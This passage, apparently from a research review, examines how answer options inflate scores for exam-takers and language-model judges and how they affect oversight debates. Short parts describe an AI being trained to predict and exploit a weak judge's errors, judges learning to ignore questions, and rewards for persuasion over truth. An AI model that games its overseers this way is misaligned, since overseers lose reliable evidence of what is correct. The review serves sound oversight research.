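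People who guess blindly spread themselves evenly over the options, so about as many should pick the least popular distractor as the right answer. On average, only 1% of examinees chose that distractor, so blind guessing leaves almost all of the 15-point gap unexplained. Examinees may still have guessed after eliminating some options, because they would have eliminated the least plausible distractor first. But the figures rule out the purely random guessing that the guessing formula assumes, at least for well-prepared students in an exam that matters.

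Mee and colleagues also looked at negative cueing and found that 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options. The most popular distractor was not significantly more popular on these questions than on the others, although earlier researchers had blamed such reversals on a single very attractive distractor. Some of the reversals may be noise, since a difference of four or five points can easily arise by chance with about 176 people answering each short-answer version.

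### Options also explain the question

Answer options help partly by clarifying the question, apart from any help they give in remembering or recognising the answer. Mee's team removed the options from 100 professionally edited multiple-choice questions, and three physicians judged 29 of the questions too ambiguous to score. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is clear above a list of five laboratory tests. Without the list, a student could defensibly answer with a scan, a biopsy or a more careful physical examination.

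One question that survived this screening shows the same problem. The correct answer to "What is the most appropriate next step in diagnosis?" was that the patient needed no further tests. The options made students at least consider that possibility. The question became very difficult without them, probably because many students assumed that the examiner wanted the name of a test.

Students in Leiden also complained that they could not tell how specific their short answers had to be. In free response, an answer that is right but too general counts as wrong. If the same student later picks the exact wording from a list, this looks like positive cueing, but the list may have shown the student only how specific the examiner wanted the answer to be. A comparison of a judge's selections with the judge's free answers has to allow for this, or it will underestimate what the judge knows.

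Students also took longer to write answers than to choose them. Mee and colleagues measured an average of 105 seconds without options and 83 seconds with them. Typing a few words wouldn't take that much extra time, so students were apparently searching their memories for longer or working out what the question meant.

### Pooling the studies

*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) pooled score comparisons for 1,191 students in six cohorts. On average, students scored 0.52 standard deviations lower on very short answer questions than on multiple choice questions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher, so the result is compatible with no difference. The results also varied between cohorts far more than chance would explain.

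The disagreement came from one study, by Dhok and colleagues (2023), in which students scored one standard deviation higher on short-answer questions. When the reviewers removed it, the remaining cohorts' results agreed closely and the difference became significant, at 0.86 standard deviations in favour of questions with answer options.

There is reason to distrust the outlier apart from its result, because its investigators marked the short answers by hand, which leaves room for leniency. Even so, Sher and colleagues are too generous in assigning "high certainty" to their conclusion. The six cohorts come from only three studies, or two without the outlier. Two of the five remaining cohorts are the Leiden courses described above, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm the Leiden result. It adds only three year groups from one other study.

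*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023), a broader meta-analysis, gives firmer support. It combined 392 results from 102 studies of school, university and aptitude tests. Test-takers scored 0.65 standard deviations higher when they could choose from options (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). If scores follow a bell curve, this moves an average test-taker to about the 74th percentile of scores without options.

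### The case that format hardly matters

Many testing researchers have nevertheless concluded that the two formats measure the same thing. Breuer's own data partly support this conclusion, since people who did well in one format tended to do well in the other, with an average correlation of 0.67. In 2003, Michael Rodriguez had found the same figure by combining 67 studies.

Random error limits how strongly two tests of the same knowledge can correlate, so a correlation of 0.67 is not necessarily modest. If two tests measure exactly the same ability with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, they will correlate at about √(r₁r₂). For the first-year course in Leiden, that is √(0.74 × 0.57), or 0.65. For the second-year course, it is 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.67 could therefore mean that two unreliable tests measure the same ability, or that two reliable tests measure somewhat different abilities.

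Wording also matters. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) reports that Rodriguez found correlations close to 1 between the two formats when they used the same question text.

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-grade pupils the same mathematical and verbal questions in three formats, one requiring a written answer and two offering options. The formats were equivalent for mathematics, but for verbal comprehension the written version measured something different from both versions with options. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, tested whether explaining the results of an American computer science exam for secondary-school pupils required two underlying abilities, one for each format, and found that one was enough. They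 note that pupils might not have had time to develop separate skills in a single year's course.

The largest samples come from two international studies of fourth-graders, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics, each with well over 100,000 children. Schult and Sparfeldt found that questions with options measured average readers somewhat more precisely, while written answers worked better for very weak and very strong readers. For German children, scores in both formats correlated at about 0.5 with school grades, and the correlations differed between formats by only 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. Some of this agreement comes from how the questions were selected, since developers of such studies usually pretest questions and discard those that fit poorly with the rest.

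In medicine the evidence conflicts. Hift concluded from a wide review that the two formats can test higher-order thinking equally well, and that multiple-choice results may even predict later clinical competence better. But a newer Leiden study, *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026), found that short-answer scores were more closely related to students' grades. It analysed six real exams that mixed short-answer and multiple-choice questions. Among 902 first-year students, short-answer scores alone explained 61% to 67% of the variation in average grades, depending on the cohort, while multiple-choice scores explained 44% to 58%.

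Short answers had this advantage even though most of the exams behind those grades were multiple-choice, but it varied between groups. In the first-year group, judged by grades from students' first attempts, short answers were significantly better at identifying the top fifth of students but not the bottom fifth. In the group followed for two years, they were significantly better at identifying the bottom fifth but not the top fifth. Van Wijk and colleagues (2026) call the differences modest.

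The lack of cues may also explain less of the higher reliability of short answers in Leiden than it seems to, because short-answer questions are also harder. A question separates people best when about half of them get it right, and short-answer questions tend to be closer to that level of difficulty. Mee and colleagues found in simulations that difficulty alone could account for the advantage. They also calculated that the slightly higher reliability of short answers in one British study (0.73 against 0.69) would disappear if examiners used the time saved by offering options to ask more questions.

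### Ranking people and counting right answers

Answer options can raise people's scores a great deal while barely changing how they rank. A correlation between the two formats would not show that increase, because it ignores averages. If options added exactly 18 points to everyone's score, the formats would correlate perfectly, yet a judge who is right 52% of the time without options would appear to be right 70% of the time. Factor analysis, the method Bennett's team used, also works from correlations, so it cannot detect such a shift either. Breuer and colleagues found both a fairly strong correlation between formats and a score difference of 0.65 standard deviations in the same body of research.

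In many exams, students' ranking matters more than their exact scores. Palmer and Devitt (2007), in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, cite an 11-point advantage from cueing and consider it tolerable. They argue that if open questions reveal nothing more about the students, examiners can keep the cheaper multiple-choice format and adjust the grades.

Oversight often requires knowing how many answers are right. A developer choosing between two people to hire as a judge can rank them using either question format. But a developer training a model on the judges' verdicts needs to know how many are wrong, which a ranking does not show.

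Subtracting a constant is also not enough to adjust the scores, because cueing varies so much between questions. Among the first-year students in Leiden who started with short answers, 14% showed positive cueing on the median question, but 62.5% did on one question. In Mee's exam, the difficulty of a question with options correlated at only 0.64 with its difficulty without them. If novices gain more from options than experts do, a correction estimated from knowledgeable judges answering easy questions will be too small for novices answering hard ones.

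The problem is smaller when an experimenter compares two oversight methods using the same options, since cueing inflates both scores, though perhaps not equally. If a method works by bringing the right answer to the judge's mind, a multiple-choice test could understate its benefit because the options already do some of that. These studies also don't show how accurate a judge is in the accept/reject format.

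Free answers also reveal what kind of mistake someone is making. In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka (1987) gave 285 eighth-graders a test on adding fractions, about half of them with answer options, and concluded that the format matters for diagnosing misconceptions. A pupil who adds the tops and the bottoms separately will write that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, which shows the teacher the error. If 2/5 is not among the options, the pupil has to pick another answer, and the teacher can't see how the pupil went wrong. Answer options can likewise keep an experimenter from seeing how an AI has misled a judge.

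### Clues that need no knowledge of the subject

Recognising "ACE inhibitors" takes some pharmacology. Other cues require none, and people who are good at spotting them are called test-wise. Imagine a question hidden behind a sheet of paper, with only these options showing:

- aspirin, 100 mg daily
- aspirin, 100 mg weekly
- aspirin, 500 mg daily
- ibuprofen, 100 mg daily

If a question writer creates each wrong option by changing one detail of the right answer, the right answer will have the most in common with the other options. This makes it the best guess for someone who doesn't know the answer. The University of Hamburg's *Avoidance of Cues*, a guide for examiners, warns against this pattern and against placing too many right answers in positions C and D.

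Length is another clue. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* explains that question writers add qualifications to the right answer to make it indisputable, which makes it longer than the others. Absolute words such as "always" and "never" usually mark a false statement, because one exception can refute it. A right answer may also repeat a key word from the question.

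Grammar can give an answer away even more directly. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* includes a question that begins "The easiest way to get an update on medical information is" and offers books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet" is singular, so only it fits the verb "is". Another example asks what a blood test would show in a drowsy young patient with abdominal pain and vomiting. Three of the five options are low, high and normal blood sugar. One of those must be true of any patient, so a test-wise student can ignore the other two options without knowing any medicine.

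Such flaws appear even in important exams. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* studied Spain's national entry exam for medical specialties from 2009 to 2013 and found clues that could help test-wise candidates in about 20% of the questions in the last years of that period. In the 2009 exam, the right answer was also more often the third or fourth option than any other.

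The measured effects of flawed questions on scores are fairly small. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* reports that students averaged 66% on questions whose longest option was correct and 62% on questions without that flaw. The gap was similar for implausible distractors, at 51% with them and 47% without. It was larger for clues from eponymous terms, which are named after a person, at 71% with them and 63% without. Writers had expected negatively phrased questions to lower scores, but students did better on them.

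Test-wiseness is unlikely to explain most of the gap between formats, because NBME edits its questions to remove the clues that test-wise students use, and students in Mee's experiment still scored 15 points higher when given options. Less carefully edited questions are more vulnerable to test-wiseness. Question writers tend to write the right answer more carefully than the distractors, and both students and language models can exploit the difference.

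## How language models use answer options, and how free answers are graded

Hiding the question from a model shows how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several popular benchmarks in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on part of each dataset, showing it only the options and which of them the answer key marks as correct. Where a dataset had no training portion, they trained on half of the test questions. The model then answered held-out questions, again seeing only the options. It would have scored at chance level if it had no choice-only shortcut, meaning a way to pick the right option from features of the options alone.

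| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Share solved after removing lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU draws on human exams in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options instead of four. SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, which the model did not see either. The values in the last column come from the knowledge-or-guess formula, with the shortcut treated as knowledge. Each is still a minimum, because a better classifier might find cues that this one missed.

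Models can achieve some of this success without tricks, by knowing which option is true. Anyone who knows that swallowed gum passes through the body can choose that statement over "swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years" without reading a question. High accuracy on TruthfulQA may partly reflect such knowledge, but it still means that the benchmark does not test whether the model understood the question.

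### Why distractors written by a model can make it worse

MMLU-Pro adds distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. These cut the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the accuracy of a model that had learned the shortcuts and was tested without the question rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

A likely reason is that people wrote the original four options and a language model wrote the six added ones. A language model's distractors tend to be similar in vocabulary, length and level of detail, so a classifier that recognises this style can rule them out without any knowledge of the subject. If it ruled out all six, it would be left with the original four, from which it could already pick the correct answer 39% of the time. The figures fit this explanation well, though MMLU-Pro's questions also differ from MMLU's.

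Having one model write both the questions and the options does not solve the problem. YourBench, a tool that does this from a source document, produced a replica of MMLU on which accuracy reached 61% when models saw only the options. The right answer comes from the document while the model has to invent the wrong ones, and this difference may introduce other clues to which option is correct.

It is also hard to clean a dataset of cues that reveal the right answer. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, and models prompted without the text could reach 70%. Researchers then selected a subset, called GoldenSwag, on which such prompting works less well. Chandak's fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original. The selection had removed items that a prompted model could answer without the text, but kept cues that a trained model could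 learn.

### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut in use

Chandak's classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it could learn which features predict the correct answer. A model that simply takes the test has not had that training. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B, without fine-tuning it, with the MMLU-Pro options but no question, its accuracy was 23%, above chance but far below the classifier's 41%.

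A model that can exploit the options may not need to once it sees the question. If a model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro when given both the questions and the options, we can't subtract the 34% in the table to correct for shortcuts, because the model may also know the answers to those questions. The experiment shows how many items a model could solve by a shortcut, but not how a particular model solved them.

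Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by over 20% across the models when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from options. Human annotators had already discarded questions that made no sense without options. The drop combines the effects of losing shortcuts, elimination, and the cueing that also helps people, so it does not measure any one of them separately.

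The risk is greatest for trained judges. A judge model rewarded for picking the answer marked correct from two options is in the same position as the classifier, and it may learn to ignore the question and the AI systems' arguments. Experimenters who build debates from benchmark questions can check for this by giving the trained judge only the options.

### The order of the options

The order of the answers also affects language models' judgments. To measure this, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge that prefers "ACE inhibitors" to "diuretics" should do so in either order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict.

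Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a second measure, position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first position. It can differ greatly from the flip rate. For example, a judge might pick the first position in both orders on 30% of pairs, the second position in both orders on 10%, and the same answer in both orders on the other 60%. Its flip rate is 40%, but the first position wins 60% of the verdicts, so its position bias is 0.10. If the flips had split evenly between the positions, the position bias would be zero and the flip rate would still be 40%. Leaving ties aside, the flip rate is always at least twice the position bias.

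Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which implies that Qwen changed its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Larger and newer models were generally less biased, but not always. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, while GPT-5.4, released a month later, had 0.083. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all stay below 0.05, but only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did.

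Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet had a position bias above 0.10.

Flip rates in other recent studies are high enough to matter:

- Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 32% of the pairs in LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark, and that four MiniMax models flipped on 12% to 15%.
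- *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight model judges compare chatbot responses containing advertising. They broke consistency 31% of the time on average, and the best of them 24%.
- Judges of English-to-Chinese translations in *FiRE* (2026) changed about a third of their verdicts, though reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally steadier.
- In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. Tossing a coin each time would give 50%.

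Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across their eight judges. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. A flip rate of 32% therefore caps its average accuracy at 84%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which compared model judges with teachers ranking texts by difficulty, found no such link between overall consistency and agreement with the human ranking. The flips occurred mostly on pairs of nearly equal difficulty, where a wrong verdict barely changes a ranking, which may explain the lack of a link.

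That pattern is a problem for scalable oversight. Two answers can differ greatly in accuracy and still look equally good to a judge who lacks the knowledge to tell them apart, and the judge then chooses based on their position.

An experimenter also cannot look up a judge's bias once and correct for it, because the bias can vary between datasets. Norman and colleagues measured a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, and found a strong preference for the second answer. In 99.9% of the cases where the model clearly stuck to one position, it favoured the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed hardly any overall preference for either position on the same dataset.

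### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and in effect forces the judge to abstain on some pairs. In the example above, the judge would return 60 verdicts for every 100 pairs. Those verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge with a false belief will choose the same wrong answer in both orders.

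Randomising the order takes fewer resources and prevents a worse error. In the original RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, the better response always came first, so a judge that always picked the first response would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before using it. When the order is random, a verdict based on position is a guess, so the corrections for guessing apply.

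Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes only four runs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies the same idea to judges that grade a single answer. Such a judge still chooses from a list of possible scores, and position bias appears there too. The paper balances this bias with 2n orderings for a scale of n points, or ten for a five-point scale. Moving from selection to accept/reject therefore doesn't remove order effects if the prompt lists the possible verdicts.

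Training may reduce judges' sensitivity to answer order. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that some developers now reward judges for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a judge could learn to be consistent by always preferring the longer answer.

### Three ways to grade without a list

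A model that writes its own answer can't exploit a set of options or favour certain positions in it. But someone then has to grade the answer, and there are several ways to do that.

In answer matching, the grader receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the reference is "ACE inhibitors" and the model answers "drugs like lisinopril, which block angiotensin-converting enzyme", the grader needs to understand the wording but does not need to know what causes a cough.

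In ordinary accept/reject, the judge receives only the question and the response, with no reference answer, so it has to know or work out whether the response is right.

A third method keeps the options but shows them one at a time. The model under test earns credit only if it accepts the right option and rejects every distractor. This is much harder than picking from a list, which only requires rating the right option as more plausible than the rest. On a question with four options, a model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66% of the time.

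Chandak and colleagues compared the methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and a rule-based program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions supplied the ground truth. They measured agreement with Scott's π,

π = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if they kept their overall shares of "right" and "wrong". It has the same form as the correction for guessing, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

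| Method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

Access to a reference answer improved grading more than a roughly 400-fold difference in model size did. The same DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when it could see the reference.

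The rows measure two different things. In the top two, Qwen2.5-7B takes a different test on the same problem, and π measures how well its result on that test predicts whether its free answer was right. In the other rows, a separate model grades the free answer itself. The low figure for multiple choice therefore mostly means that models often pick right answers they can't produce, which accounts for 85% of the disagreements.

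Judging each option separately put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. At those accuracies, however, a π of 0.43 means that the two tests agreed on only about 71% of the problems, when unrelated results would agree on half. The overall scores were close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The method could therefore be good enough for a developer who wants a benchmark score, but not for one who wants to reward the right answers.

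### How much of the advantage is built in

Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are in ordinary language. People graded 800 responses from four leading models on each benchmark, often spending more than a minute on a response. Small models that compared each response with a reference answer agreed with the human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more harmful kind of error.

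The comparison favours matching, however, because all of the ground truth in the experiment also came from matching. The questions were too specialised for the human graders to judge unaided, so they compared each response with the reference answer, as the rule-based program did on MATH. Unsurprisingly, matching reproduced the ground truth best. If a reference answer was wrong, both the matcher and the ground truth were wrong, and this counted as agreement. The physics benchmarks with faulty official solutions show that reference answers can often be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

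The researchers also removed more than half of the questions, keeping only those with a single correct answer that a person could reach without seeing the options. Matching answers to a reference has no obvious use for translations, summaries or proofs, because good answers can look completely different. Suppose a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop. A grader can check a proposed network by tracing its lines to find the loop, but comparing it with a reference network may be laborious, and most correct answers would not match.

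*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows the same weakness in factual questions. Graders using references wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a correct answer may fail to match because the references omit it. On 26 correct answers that the references had missed, judges given only the references gave average scores of around 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges given retrieved facts instead.

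*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports both benefits and harms from giving a judge a reference answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 0.65 without help, 0.85 with relevant background knowledge and 0.92 with the reference answer. On summaries, a reference made the judge more likely to flag correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring procedures. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many, which seems right as far as the evidence goes.

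### Judges that overrule the reference

Matching also assumes that the grader will follow the reference even when the grader would have given a different answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones and instructing thirteen model judges to grade against the false ones. Half of the answers matched the false reference and half matched the original, so guessing would have scored 50%.

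GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to science questions correctly with the original references, but only 49.8% when the references were randomly swapped. The judges' typical error was to reject answers that matched the reference they had been told to use. When the false reference matched the answer a judge would have given itself, its accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the judges could do the task, and that the conflict between the reference and their own answer caused the failures. Telling them more firmly to follow the reference, or showing them examples, did not fix the problem.

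Lee and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the weakness persists in more capable models. Larger models without reasoning were sometimes worse than smaller ones, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B scored 85% on the swapped science questions, compared with 49% for the ordinary version.

Judges are sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice that a reference was wrong and grade the answer correctly anyway. In oversight, however, an expert's true answer that surprises a weak judge looks to that judge just like a mistake in the reference.

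### Without a reference answer

Answer matching is the most accurate of these methods, but it needs a reference answer, which nobody has for the tasks where oversight matters most. It is still very useful for research on questions with known answers, where it lets researchers grade a judge's free answers at little expense and so measure how much the judge knew before seeing any options.

Judges without reference answers have improved since Chandak's experiment. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues measured agreement on these pairs with Cohen's κ, which is closely related to Scott's π, and found 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't show that judges have improved on questions they can't answer, since newer models can also solve far more of the questions themselves.

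Krumdick and colleagues separated the two. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions. Six models answered these and 40 corrected questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with one the judge had written, or with one written by a human expert. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers knew which ones each judge had got right. The table shows κ for GPT-4o.

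| Task and GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the right one of two responses, own answer right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the right one of two responses, own answer wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Accept or reject one response, own answer right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Accept or reject one response, own answer wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

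Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses poorly on questions it had itself answered wrongly, especially when it saw only one response. An expert's reference answer almost eliminated this weakness. The higher scores for choosing between two responses don't prove that this format is better, because the researchers built every pair from one right and one wrong response, a guarantee that someone judging new answers would not have.

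### When the judge writes its own reference

A judge can write its own reference answer instead of relying on an expert's. In Krumdick's selection task, this improved all five judges on questions they had answered correctly but none on questions they had answered wrongly. On the wrongly answered questions, GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error overlap. In the accept/reject task, results were mixed for both groups of questions, so the benefit of a self-written reference is clear only when the judge has two responses to compare with it.

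A subtly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one. When Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references to include a mistake that changed the final answer, κ across the judges was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with references from unrelated questions. The judges could evidently ignore an unrelated answer, but a plausible mistake led them to reject correct responses.

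In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the method of comparing each answer with the judge's own, using eleven judges that accepted or rejected answers from weaker models. The judges were normally too lenient: on MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that was correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. The method improved on ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions itself. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will vary between datasets, and that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalise a correct one for differing from it.

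A simple model shows what this means for a weak judge. Let g be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and c the probability that the AI's answer is right, and suppose these are independent. If both are wrong, let s be the probability that they made the same mistake. A judge that accepts exactly the answers that match its own gives the correct verdict with probability

g + (1 − g)(1 − c)(1 − s).

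The first term covers questions the judge can answer, where comparing its answer with the one being graded always works. The second covers questions where the two answers are different but both wrong, so the judge rejects a wrong answer only because it doesn't match its own.

In Lin's experiments the judges were mostly stronger than the models they judged. With g at 0.7, c at 0.5 and s at 0.2, the judge is right 82% of the time. In scalable oversight, the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If g is 0.3, c is 0.9 and s is still 0.2, the judge is right only 36% of the time, while a judge that accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Real judges don't match answers so mechanically, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. But the closer a judge comes to this procedure, the more often it rejects correct answers because its own answer is wrong.

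Most of those errors are wrong rejections, which only withhold a reward, and about 95% of the answers the judge accepts in the second example are right. The errors matter more during training, because the AI is rewarded for agreeing with the judge. On the 70% of questions that the judge gets wrong, the right answer gets no reward and the judge's wrong answer gets full marks. An AI that learns to predict those mistakes will drive s towards 1, and the judge will end up rewarding it for giving the judge's own answers.

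An expert can prevent this by checking the reference before the judge uses it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its verified answers as references. The resulting κ was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for references written by experts. Checking a model's answer may take an expert less time than writing one, if the expert can tell whether it is right.

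## Debates over two given answers

Most debate experiments avoid the lack of reference answers by taking questions from benchmarks. The experimenter keeps each question's correct answer and one distractor, and assigns two debaters to argue for one each. The judge reads the debate and picks an answer, which the experimenter checks against the answer key. A judge who learns nothing from the debate and guesses will be right half the time.

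In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, by contrast, the AIs chose their own answers and neither had to lie. The researchers assigned roles only in their experiment, where one AI had to be honest and the other had to lie. They reasoned that if the honest AI could beat any liar, honesty would be the best strategy, and an AI trained to win would learn to be honest.

The judge in that experiment was a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. With six pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In each debate, both AIs saw the whole image, named a digit each, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest AI won on 88.9% of the images.

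Choosing between two digits is normally easier than choosing between ten, but Irving and colleagues gave the liar a large advantage by running debates about all nine wrong digits for each image and counting the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. A judge who tossed a coin in each debate would get all nine right on only one image in 512. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and the judge chose from all ten. The honest AI still won 74.4% of the time, so the improvement over 59.4% came from the choice of pixels, not from a shorter list of options.

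### Stories the judge has not read

Later experiments replaced the pixels with text. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages such as science-fiction stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-round and then two-round debates with human debaters and judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) recount that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

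Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates, in which the judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Most annotators had got each question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but all had got it right with unlimited time. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

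In the knowledge-or-guess model, those figures correspond to knowing 68% and 48% of the answers. The correction suits this experiment better than most because the judges started with almost no basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to make a difference.

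*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with language models as debaters. The experiments also used QuALITY, pairing each correct answer with its best distractor, and both people and models judged. The table shows the accuracy in each experiment, with the share of answers known (k) in parentheses.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
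|---|---|---|---|
| People, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% (0%) | 74% (48%) | 84% (68%) |
| People, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% (20%) | 78% (56%) | 88% (76%) |
| Models, model debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% (−4%) | 54% (8%) | 76% (52%) |

The people in Khan's experiment scored 60% without reading the story or any arguments. Some of that may be luck, and some may come from cues in the answer choices themselves.

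The 54% accuracy of model judges after consultancy is harder to interpret, because accuracy alone can't show whether a judge trusted the consultant or ignored it. Khan and colleagues had the consultant argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 50%, the same as a judge who ignored the consultant and guessed.

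Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The difference matters because training AIs on a judge's verdicts also rewards persuasiveness.

It is less clear that the arguments themselves helped. Kenton and colleagues point out that Khan's judges did even better when they saw the debaters' verified quotations without the arguments. In these experiments, debate may have worked mainly by showing judges the relevant parts of a story they could not otherwise read.

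### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested this by running debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the AIs could read an article that the judge could not. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, science, mathematics and logic. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

The source of the wrong answer varied by task. For ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers picked one of the incorrect options at random. For each mathematics problem, a model wrote 32 short programs, and the researchers picked one that gave the right result and one that did not. For the logic puzzles, they negated the statements in the correct chain of reasoning.

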